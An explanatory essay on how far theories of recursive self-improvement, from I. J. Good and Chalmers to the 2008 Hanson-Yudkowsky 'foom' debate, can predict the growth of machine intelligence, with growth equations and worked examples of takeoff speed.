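# How far theories of recursive self-improvement can predict the growth of machine intelligence

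## What the theories claim and what it means for them to predict

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict where the process leads. Some theorists hold that machine intelligence will grow differently from every earlier technology, because the technology being improved also does the improving. Others reply that nobody has tested this theory, and that forecasters should reason from patterns that economists have checked against past growth and innovation. A more recent group represents the feedback in growth models, whose outcomes depend on quantities that researchers can try to estimate.

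### Good's argument and the step it lacks

The classic statement of the argument is a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) identifies forerunners in an earlier paper by Good and in Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. Laid out step by step, with one missing step added, Good's 1965 argument runs as follows.

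1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than any human.
4. Humans designed the first such machine, so it can design something better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

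The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in Good's argument, which is that humans designed the first machine. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) rebuilds the argument so that opponents can see exactly which claims they could deny. It also treats separately the question of whether anyone will build such a machine, which Good's definition leaves out.

If somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine, it can design a better one, and we can grant that the better one can design a better one still. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but these premises don't establish that, because each machine can improve on the last while the total gain stays small. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if the series continues forever, the gains compound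 to only about 21 per cent.

The argument can also fail if successive generations take too long to produce. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, twenty-five generations bring a more than tenfold improvement. But if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the twenty-fifth arrives after about 33 million years.

Good needed a further premise about how the difficulty of the next improvement compares with the ability of the machine that attempts it. Chalmers's version, the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He names three ways it might fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He also shows that the argument needs the thesis to hold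 only for some family of designs, and only for enough steps. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, his illustrative figure, then forty-nine steps of 10 per cent would suffice.

The gap leaves Good's conclusion an open empirical question rather than a deduction, but does not refute it. Economists now treat it as an empirical question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's sentence and responds that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the feedback.

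### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, which METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted in a 2026 note. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback in which the abilities of AI systems help to make better ones. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Even one author may use more than one sense. In June 2026, the month he and Favaro published their definition, Clark distinguished that "maximalist" sense from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of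 Recursive Self-Improvement*).

These senses don't always apply together. An engineer who uses a coding assistant to write part of the training code for its next version has set up recursive self-improvement only in the loosest sense. Research could be fully automated without accelerating, because each advance might still be harder than the last. Growth could also speed up while humans still did much of the work. A claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which sense they mean.

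This report uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to mean that AI systems contribute to making better AI systems, which then contribute more. The term doesn't imply any particular speed. This definition is close to the one the philosopher Toby Ord adopts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Ord includes cases in which humans still do nearly everything and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out.

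The stronger claims have separate names. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is progress that keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay constant. An *intelligence explosion* is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Some authors define an intelligence explosion more strictly, such as Cunningham and colleagues, who use the term to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

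### The exchange of 2008 and its vocabulary

The dispute took its present form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* over whether an AI could raise its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky expected growth to follow a different pattern once the system making the improvements could itself be improved, while Hanson trusted generalisations that researchers on economic growth had tested against many past innovations. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. By Hanson's account they agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly and without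 warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky distinguished the *object level*, the thing being improved, from the *meta-level*, the process that improves it. When a gardener breeds tomatoes, the tomatoes are the object level, and the gardener's skill and methods are the meta-level. Twenty years of breeding may produce an excellent tomato, but the tomato doesn't make the gardener a better breeder. An AI system that does AI research is unusual because it can be both the thing being improved and part of the process that improves it.

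The other terms concern how to forecast. An *inside view* is a forecast based on the causal details of the case. For example, someone planning a new kitchen can list the jobs, estimate the days for each and add them up. An *outside view* is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, such as how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The past cases used for comparison, here the neighbours' kitchens, are the *reference class*.

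For kitchen renovations, the outside view usually gives the better forecast, because people overlook problems such as burst pipes and late deliveries. But it depends on a sensible reference class, and reasonable people can disagree about whether to count only kitchens or every building job in the street. Most of the disagreement about machine intelligence is over this choice. Hanson compared its arrival to earlier jumps in growth, such as farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought nothing in history was close enough, except possibly the origin of life.

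### The growth equation

The premise missing from Good's argument can take a compact mathematical form. Many recent models, as Ord explains, build on an equation of this kind:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is machine capability, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. (Ord calls this exponent r, which other authors use for a different quantity.) When A doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. If p = 1, the speed also doubles, and capability grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. If p = 0.5, the speed rises by about 41 per cent, and if p = 2, it quadruples.

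The exponent p therefore reflects the net result of two opposing effects. A more capable machine does more research, but the remaining problems may be harder. Good's premises support the first effect but give no reason to expect any particular value of p.

The difference is clearest in doubling times. To double, a system at level A must gain a further A. Its speed of improvement is proportional to A^p, so the time this takes is proportional to A^(1−p). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table lists doubling times for a system whose first doubling takes two years.

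| p | Curve | Successive doubling times (years) | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight line | 2, 4, 8, 16 | never |
| 0.5 | slower than exponential | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never |
| 1.5 | faster than exponential | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | after about 6.8 years |
| 2 | faster than exponential | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | after 4 years |

When p is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The bottom row matches an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would double the speed of the AI researchers and so halve the time to the next doubling. Chalmers calls this a speed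 explosion. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, which could happen with or without it, because running faster does not in itself make a machine more intelligent.

Nobody needs to believe in the infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. Bacteria grow exponentially until they run short of food, so the apparent exponential is only the lower part of an S-shaped curve. A curve with p above 1 could likewise fit well for a while, perhaps across an enormous range of capability, and then fail as growth approached some limit. On this reading, the singularity is a date by which a limit the model leaves out must have taken effect.

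The equation has other limits. It holds k constant, so it describes a system whose outside inputs do not grow. If a laboratory keeps hiring researchers and buying chips, capability can accelerate with p well below 1, but that acceleration would end when the spending did. An observed speedup therefore does not prove that growth is self-sustaining. The exponent p may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration for a time and then weakens. The sharp boundary at p = 1 is specific to this family of equations. Ord gives the example of dA/dt = A log A, whose solution eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date.

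Values of p just below and just above 1 also produce similar early data, despite their opposite long-run outcomes. If the first doubling again takes two years, an eightfold gain takes about 6.4 years when p is 0.9, 6 years when p is 1, and 5.6 years when p is 1.1. Anyone with a few years of noisy measurements would struggle to tell these cases apart, although only a p of 1.1 leads to a singularity, about thirty years from the start.

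### Four things to predict

A theory of machine intelligence can be right or wrong about four separate things: whether growth accelerates, what curve it follows, when it happens, and at what level it stops.

Acceleration by itself is a modest claim about direction. Yudkowsky was explicit in 2008 that his reasoning went no further. He was willing to say "things should speed up here", but not that a given doubling time should fall by half. Two people could agree with him about the direction and still disagree about the shape of the growth. One might assume a p of 1.1 and the other a p of 2, which in the table correspond to three decades and four years.

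Predicting dates requires more than the growth equation, which measures time from some initial level of capability. A forecaster must find out separately when the world reaches that level. Forecasts of dates have a poor record. Chalmers lists Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021. Both dates have passed, and Yudkowsky had already given up his estimate by the time Chalmers wrote. A missed date does not refute the claim that growth would accelerate once such machines existed, but a theorist who only ever says "eventually" runs very little risk of being proven wrong.

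The basic equation is least informative about the stopping level, since for every positive p the curve rises without limit. A modeller who wants a plateau has to add a term for it, and usually has little evidence about where the plateau should be. Chalmers argues from physics that there must be limits, and that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. The plateau could therefore be at ten times human ability or at a million times, and the early part of the curve could look the same in both cases. Good did not try to predict that far ahead. He wrote that later machines would have ultraintelligent designers, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

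Later sections judge each theory on these four matters separately.

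## The structural view: growth changes when the improver is what is improved

Good's argument left open how strongly a machine's ability would feed back into its own growth. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky addressed this by asking what had produced improvements since life began, and how often the improver had itself improved. He concluded that it almost never had. If he was right, every growth curve on record comes from a world in which the improver stayed roughly the same, and nobody should expect those curves to hold for a machine that redesigns itself. This is a *structural theory* because it predicts growth from how the process of improvement is organised, and in particular from whether the improver itself improves.

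### What did the improving

Yudkowsky's basic concept is an *optimisation process*, meaning anything that reliably hits small targets in a very large space of possibilities. If you jumble the parts of a car at random, you will almost never get something that drives, so a street full of cars is a sign that an optimisation process made them. Human engineers are one example, and natural selection is another, although it has no foresight.

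In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argues that for roughly the first nine billion years of the universe, no process of search built on its own earlier results. Stars that burned longer or brighter didn't pass on those traits, so each new star started afresh. This changed when a molecule began to copy itself and sometimes made mistakes. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying, became more common and made mistakes of their own, so the search now continued from its best results so far. Yudkowsky thought the quantity of living matter hardly mattered compared with this search. If someone had replaced the first few tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells, the mass of life on Earth would have fallen, but the history of life would have jumped forward by billions of years.

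Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than mutation and selection, but a cat does nothing to improve natural selection. In Yudkowsky's terms, the object level grew enormously while the meta-level barely changed. The exceptions were cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, which changed how selection itself worked. Biologists organise the history of life around these changes, and Yudkowsky took this as a hint of how much even a crude improvement at the meta-level matters.

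Human brains are much faster optimisers than natural selection, which needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interlocking parts in an afternoon. People also pass on what they learn, which a beaver can't do. But their brains have the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Writing and science improved how people think, and history sped up after each of them, though Yudkowsky considered them shallow changes compared with the brain itself. The advice to test ideas by experiment, for example, only helps a brain that can already use it, so it would do nothing for a chimpanzee.

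| What does the improving | What it improves | How far the results improve the improver |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | living things | rarely (cells, DNA, sex) |
| Human brains | tools and knowledge | shallowly (writing, science) |
| An AI that redesigns itself | its own design, among other things | potentially at every step |

Moore's law is the long-running trend for computing power to double roughly every year and a half. Human engineers produced that trend, and their neurons ran at the same speed throughout. Yudkowsky accepted extending the trend from 2008 to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, because humans would no longer be doing the engineering. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he thought, progress should speed up regardless of the earlier trend.

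*Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why Yudkowsky trusted this kind of reasoning. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because he resembles other people who drank it and died, or you can work out what the poison does to his nerves and muscles. The second method would give an answer even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, and Yudkowsky wanted to use it to predict machine intelligence. Hanson objected that such home-made causal accounts had no record of success.

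Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on the posts, disputed the claim that the human improver has stood still. He argued that people think with language, machines and one another as well as with their brains, and that this larger improver has changed a great deal since people lived in mud huts. If so, the familiar growth curves already include the feedback. I think this is the best early objection to the argument from levels, though how much it weakens the argument depends on how strong the feedback has been.

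### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky listed several ways in which a steady process can produce sudden jumps. Only recursion is peculiar to an improver that works on itself.

In a *cascade*, one improvement makes the next possible. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) loosely guesses that modelling other minds helped early hominids model their own, that this helped with language, and that language led to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals. Farming is an easier example to follow. Settled farmers traded repeatedly, trade left debts, and keeping track of debts led to writing. Over a long timescale this looks like a sudden leap, although no background process had sped up.

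A *cycle* repeatedly feeds its output back in as input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With layer 57 in place and the control rod far enough out, the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reaction run for twenty-eight minutes, so the count doubled fourteen times and rose about 16,000-fold. This happened with k at 1.0006, and the reaction would have levelled off if k had been 0.9994.

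So a tiny difference in the strength of a feedback loop can make an enormous difference to its output. But Yudkowsky conceded that software differs from uranium, because nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. A self-improving AI would need a new idea each time. A commenter called Tyrrell also used the Fermi story to argue against Yudkowsky. Fermi had a model good enough to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical, but in this debate Hanson was the one who claimed to have an established model.

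An *insight*, in this vocabulary, is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Calculus is the main example. A similar example from evolution is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, which could make far more kinds of protein than cells were using when it first appeared. Insights can set off cascades, but they don't cycle, because nobody can repeat whatever Newton did and get a calculus that is twice as powerful.

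*Recursion* happens when improvements reach the thing that makes them. *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) goes through some cases that came close and fizzled:

- An optimising compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. It can speed itself up too, but it goes on looking for the same speedups. Even a compiler that had run out of time on its first search would gain little. If the first pass made it 20 per cent faster, the next would bring the total to 24 per cent, then 24.8, with a ceiling of 25.
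- EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, worked with rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". It could rewrite these rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion at a war game without ever having played a human, and Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than either people or natural selection. It still ran out of steam, even with Lenat helping to prune its rules.
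- Douglas Engelbart's team built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s, as tools for making better tools. Hanson offered him as a precedent, since Engelbart had the right idea and a skilled team, yet lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse might make an engineer 10 per cent better at some tasks, but doesn't go off and design better mice.

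Yudkowsky never thought that closing a loop was enough. But these cases were the closest he had to historical tests of recursion, and progress faded in all of them. He attributed EURISKO's failure to a lack of insight and Engelbart's to a weak loop. Both explanations are plausible, but he gave them after the fact.

The same post adds another source of jumps, which it calls "magic". A mind smarter than ours may find routes that we can't imagine, much as the Victorians didn't imagine nanotechnology. That may well be true, but a forecaster can only conclude from it that surprises are likely.

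### How strong is the loop?

In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Hanson asked how Engelbart could have been "not recursive enough" if recursion is something a system either has or lacks. He also pointed out that some loops of mutually encouraging growth never accelerate.

Yudkowsky answered that loops differ in strength, and he illustrated this with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend buys one bond that pays $500 a year and announces that his money is now making money. It is, but the bond raises his income only once, to $100,500 a year, which is still a straight line. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, his holdings grow exponentially, at 4 per cent a year.

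You can tell which kind of loop this is by imagining that the friend finds $10,000. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his earning power, and the loop is strong. If he buys one $100 bond a year regardless, the windfall makes no lasting difference.

With Tyler's objection in mind, Yudkowsky applied this test to the chip industry to see whether Moore's law is already recursive, since chip engineers use computers. He guessed that the doubling time would rise from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and fall to perhaps seventeen if they were given sealed computers from 2018. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

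A commenter called Jed, who had worked in process engineering at Intel, wrote that computing power and progress were probably related almost linearly. He estimated that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. He was less sure about the manufacturing process, which depends on physical experiments. Yudkowsky replied that he had had no idea chip design relied so heavily on simulation. Jed's figure was one engineer's rough estimate, but it helps Tyler's case because it suggests that at least one important loop between tools and their makers was much stronger than Yudkowsky had assumed.

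### Researchers who run on their own chips

The same post centres on a thought experiment in which the engineers are software running on the chips they design. Yudkowsky called it "not the tiniest bit realistic" and used it because the arithmetic is easy.

Suppose that researchers of fixed speed take two years to double the speed of chips. Now move the researchers on to their own chips. The result is Solomonoff's speed explosion again, in which each doubling halves the calendar time that the next one needs:

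2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the chips are 1,024 times faster and about 3.996 years have passed. Yudkowsky's own figure was eighteen months per doubling, which gives a limit of three years. Ord credits Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec with expressing the idea in differential equations long before the recent economic models.

The result in this example depends mostly on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling instead takes twice as much thinking as the one before, the researchers' doubled speed cancels out the extra work, and every doubling takes 2 years. Growth is then an ordinary exponential, with no finite limit. If each doubling takes three times as much thinking as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, so progress slows down even though the researchers still run on their own chips.

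The example also requires everything else to speed up as much as the researchers do. By the tenth doubling, they would have about thirty-four hours to design a chip, manufacture it, test it and start running on it. Yudkowsky therefore assumed that robots, factories and customers all ran at chip speed. He said that if sensors and mechanical hands were the constraint, their rate of improvement belonged in the equation instead. Ord has since generalized the point. Growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the *generation time*, the time for one pass around the loop, shrinks towards zero.

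A temporary obstacle matters less when the researchers themselves run faster. Yudkowsky imagined chip progress stalling for ten years before a breakthrough. Researchers running at 64 times human speed would do those ten years of work in about eight weeks. A permanent physical limit would end the process, and he accepted that such limits exist, though he thought they were a long way off.

He criticized his own example mainly for leaving out intelligence. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but it can't do in four years what a human does in one.

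### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) tries to account for smarter minds. It identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which means how much thinking a system gets back for each unit it puts into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. This ratio plays the same role as Fermi's k, but nobody knows how to calculate it.

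The report looks for evidence in cases where something like this return can be observed. *New report* (2013), a post that summarises it, mentions a chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "The World", a crowd that voted on its moves over the internet. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that adding human brains is an inefficient way to get better thought, and that the history of growing populations may therefore understate what better brains could do.

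The most important evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection works slowly and without foresight, yet it produced modern humans from an ape-like ancestor in a few million years. If each step in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, steady selection should have produced ever smaller gains. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that the record instead shows roughly linear or even accelerating improvement. If so, a designer that understood its work should find the next steps at least as manageable.

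There are several problems with relying on this evidence. As the report discusses, selection for intelligence may have grown stronger as hominids competed with cleverer rivals, in which case gains could have stayed steady even as further steps got harder. There is also a selection effect, because only a lineage that kept getting smarter would be around to study its own past. Fossils preserve the size of brains but little evidence of their quality. The record also covers only one lineage and stops at the human level, where the forecast begins, so it is decent evidence that no barrier separated chimpanzee from human intelligence but weak evidence about what happens above the human level.

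Chalmers's proportionality thesis fills the same gap with a premise, but it doesn't guarantee fast growth. *Why AI may not foom* (2013), a blog post, turns the thesis into a differential equation and gets an ordinary exponential, which could have a doubling time of a century and still satisfy the equation. Another set of equations in the same post produced extremely sharp takeoffs for a variety of settings, so the predicted growth depends heavily on the choice of equation.

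In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the optimisation power applied to improving it, divided by its *recalcitrance*, or how hard the system is to improve further. While humans do the work, optimisation power depends on how many people and computers they can use. Once the system does most of the work, optimisation power rises with the system's own ability. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, and faster than exponential if recalcitrance declines.

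Bostrom's ratio usefully separates the two effects, but it can't be used to predict how recalcitrant AI systems will be. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* credits both Bostrom and Yudkowsky with the idea of a threshold beyond which an AI starts improving itself. It also criticizes how often people use "self-improving" as "magic words" that explain everything.

### What the view predicts

Yudkowsky was fairly careful about how much he claimed. In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, he reserved the outside view for problems that resemble many earlier ones, and exact calculation for problems in which every part is predictable, such as the path of a moon rocket. He thought that neither method works when something new changes the underlying causes, and that the best available method is then a *weak inside view*, which means picturing the causes and drawing "loose, qualitative conclusions"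 only where the arguments fall heavily on one side.

He concluded that progress would break upward from past trends, probably steeply. He gave no date or exact curve, and he doubted that even a perfect reasoner could say in advance how long an AI would take to solve a given problem, since that might depend on features of the problem that nobody had explored yet. He also allowed that progress might not stay smooth, and that it might quickly reach the limits of physics and then stop.

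The structural view rules out vastly faster and better minds making slower progress than human engineers. Yudkowsky said he would be "downright indignant" if that happened. But this prediction applies only if such minds exist, and few of his opponents would have disagreed with it.

### From a different curve to a steep one

The contested prediction is that the break will be steep. *Hard Takeoff* argues that when a system's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, they should either peter out quickly or accelerate explosively ("go FOOM"). Anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that an AI would hit this "soft takeoff keyhole".

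To check how narrow the keyhole is, we can start with the capability curve that researchers of fixed ability would produce. We assume that capability depends only on the total research done so far, then let the pace of research rise in proportion to capability, as in the chip example.

| Capability under researchers of fixed ability | Capability once the loop closes |
|---|---|
| logarithm of time | still roughly the logarithm of time |
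| square root of time | straight line |
| time to the power ⅔ | square of time |
| straight line | exponential |
| square of time | infinite at a finite date |
| exponential | infinite at a finite date (the chip example) |

Closing the loop makes every one of these curves steeper in the long run, though the first hardly changes. This supports the claim that the curve will differ, but gives less support to the claim about steepness. Across a range of diminishing returns, from the square root up to the straight line, capability keeps growing without petering out or exploding. In this family of curves, a soft takeoff therefore doesn't depend on one exact level of returns, though exponential growth may.

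Yudkowsky would reply that we can tell from history which row we are in. On his reading, human brains of constant design have produced knowledge at a roughly exponential rate or faster, and evolution improved brains at a roughly linear rate or faster. Either would put AI in the bottom half of the table. But total research effort can grow even when brains don't change. As another commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* pointed out, the semiconductor industry employed more and more researchers over the decades of Moore's law. If exponential growth required more and more researchers, a fixed number would have produced slower growth, and AI would belong higher in the table, by an amount that has to be measured.

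Jed's account of Intel is a problem here as well. If better chips strongly improved chip design, then a strong feedback loop ran for decades without petering out or exploding. According to Jed, chips had become hundreds of times more complex, which used up the extra computing power, so design cycles stayed about the same length. This looks like the version of the chip example in which each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. Intel's engineers stayed at human speed throughout, so this isn't a clean test of what would happen without them, but it does show that difficulty can keep pace with ability for a long time.

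When commenters on *Hard Takeoff* challenged his keyhole argument, Yudkowsky restated it in terms of speed. Humans would find only a small part of the range of possible speeds manageable, just as temperatures that suit life are rare in the universe. An AI's progress is therefore likely to look either hopelessly slow or overwhelmingly fast to us. On this version, even plain exponential growth would count as FOOM if the doubling time were one day.

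This is a better argument, but it treats the AI's speed as a random draw. One commenter objected that the AI's progress would start at a human pace, because humans would do all the early work of improving it, possibly for years, and it would depend on the human economy for some time after that. Another asked why nobody estimated the growth rate, since the equation in the post allowed any value and didn't distinguish fast growth from slow.

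Yudkowsky expected a jump away from the human pace because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run millions of times faster. He also thought that hardware had got far ahead of anyone's understanding of how to make it think, so whoever worked that out would already have fast machines to run it on. He thought history had nearly ruled out diminishing returns as a brake on growth, and he challenged his critics to name another brake that a capable AI couldn't remove.

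## The view that forecasts should rest on abstractions tested on past innovation

Yudkowsky had challenged his critics to name a brake that a capable AI couldn't remove. Hanson objected mainly to the concepts behind Yudkowsky's argument, such as recursion and optimisation power. Yudkowsky had largely worked these out for himself, and Hanson saw no reason to trust them yet. Hanson preferred the tested concepts of growth economics, and in their collected posts he describes his style as applying standard methods to unusual topics.

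### Abstraction, not analogy

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson argued that people who reason about causes also use abstractions, which are simplified descriptions that keep some features of a case and drop the rest. He was rejecting Yudkowsky's view of the choice as one between surface analogies and reasoning about deeper causes. That view makes Hanson's position sound weak, since a self-improving AI has little surface resemblance to a farm.

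Hanson gives the example of a hammer. You need its length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, its mass and volume to work out how awkward it is to carry, and its colour and texture if you want to hang it on a wall. Comparing a hammer with a mask by colour makes sense when you are decorating a room, but not when you are packing a toolbox. So Hanson thought that whether a feature is deep or shallow depends on what you want to know.

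In the comments on *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Hanson listed the features of machine intelligence that he was keeping in his abstraction. In Yudkowsky's scenario, growth suddenly speeds up because a feedback channel has widened. The overall capability of a mostly self-contained system grows, and that capability depends mainly on what the system knows. Hanson thought that the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry fit this description well enough to be informative, and that economists had spent decades testing ideas about such systems.

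Hanson did expect major change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by one of his critics, quotes a later statement in which he expects the world economy to go through a transition some time in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years, as it does now. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about whether a single project could cause such a jump by itself. He also wasn't very confident in the historical pattern, and in 2008 he put the chance that it wouldn't continue at between a quarter and a half.

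### Test near, apply far

Hanson thought it was much too easy to invent new concepts, since the world can be divided up in endless ways and most of them are useless. He wrote in *Test Near, Apply Far* that "far is just the wrong place to try new things," and he wanted people to try a new abstraction on familiar things before using it on remote ones.

If a physicist proposed a new kind of matter to explain the huge voids between galaxies, other physicists would want to find some nearby, or make some, before believing that it fills the voids. Hanson used similar reasoning when companies asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone with doubts should first compare the markets with other forecasting methods on questions that allow many similar forecasts in a short time.

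Yudkowsky's concepts had no such record. When Hanson met Yudkowsky in Oxford in 2008, he proposed checking whether the theory's predictions fitted known growth curves. Yudkowsky later wrote that this surprised him, because it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce numbers.

Hanson then tried a historical test in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*. If growth depends mainly on what does the improving, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with changes to the improver. He took a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, and found that perhaps two changed how natural selection works. Human history fitted no better. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing didn't help with farming. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many places without starting an industrial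 revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large enough economy could support.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into the theory. It was about how quickly a search finds better designs, and this may not show up in the number of living things or the size of an economy. For example, a new breed of wolf might be 20 per cent better at hunting but need 10 per cent more food. It would replace the old breed, but because the supply of rabbits is limited, the number of wolves would fall even though the wolves had become better hunters.

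This is a fair point about measurement, but it weakens the theory's support as well as Hanson's test. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the improver to cause a speedup if past changes didn't coincide with past speedups. If the record is too poor to show a connection, Yudkowsky can't use it as evidence for one. Hanson's test was still rough, because it used a short list of events and, as he admitted, the fossil record was too patchy for a close match.

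Yudkowsky's guess about how much Intel's engineers would gain from better computers was closer to what Hanson wanted, but Jed's experience at Intel suggested that the guess was far too low. This shows how much judgement goes into applying the concept of recursion even to a familiar industry, let alone to a machine that nobody has built. It doesn't refute the concept, because Yudkowsky may have known too little about chip design.

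In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson called the lack of such checking his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggested several ways to check an abstraction:

- Try its claims on particular examples.
- Look for patterns in the examples first, and then see which abstractions fit them.
- Where two abstractions cover the same ground, compare what they imply.

A test of this kind for recursion might compare several companies that start using their own products to do research. One forecaster would use the concept to predict which company will speed up most, and an economist would make a rival prediction from the companies' spending and staff numbers. If the first forecaster were consistently more accurate, we would have some reason to trust the concept.

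A reader of *Vet Abstractions* pointed out that respected scholars had accepted bad medical theories for centuries. Experts can accept an idea for a long time without it passing a serious test, and this applies to growth economics too. In 2008 Hanson said that thousands of researchers had used its abstractions to understand other systems, but that is weaker evidence for them than a list of successful forecasts would be.

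### Why Hanson expects many small gains

Hanson's own forecast rests on a view of how innovation usually works. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that most innovation consists of many little improvements, with a bigger one now and then. He gave the example of locomotives, where the speed or energy efficiency of the best model hasn't risen perfectly smoothly since about 1800, but even the biggest jumps are a small part of the total improvement. He also pointed to citations of research papers. A few papers get a great many citations, but they account for a fairly small share of the total, and the pattern is much the same in every field.

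Even a major insight usually needs many smaller ones before anyone can use it, which spreads out its effects. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a noticeable jump, but he didn't think it was unusual compared with the jumps of the previous seventy years.

Hanson calls progress *lumpy* when it comes in a few big pieces. Lumpiness greatly affects the chance of an early surprise. Suppose human-level AI needs a single discovery, which has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving in any given year. The average wait is 200 years, but the chance that it arrives within five years is about 2.5 per cent. If human-level AI instead needs a hundred smaller advances, one after another, each taking two years on average, the average wait is still 200 years. But quick and slow advances tend to cancel out, so the total will usually be within about 10 per cent of the average,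 and the chance that all hundred arrive within five years is practically zero.

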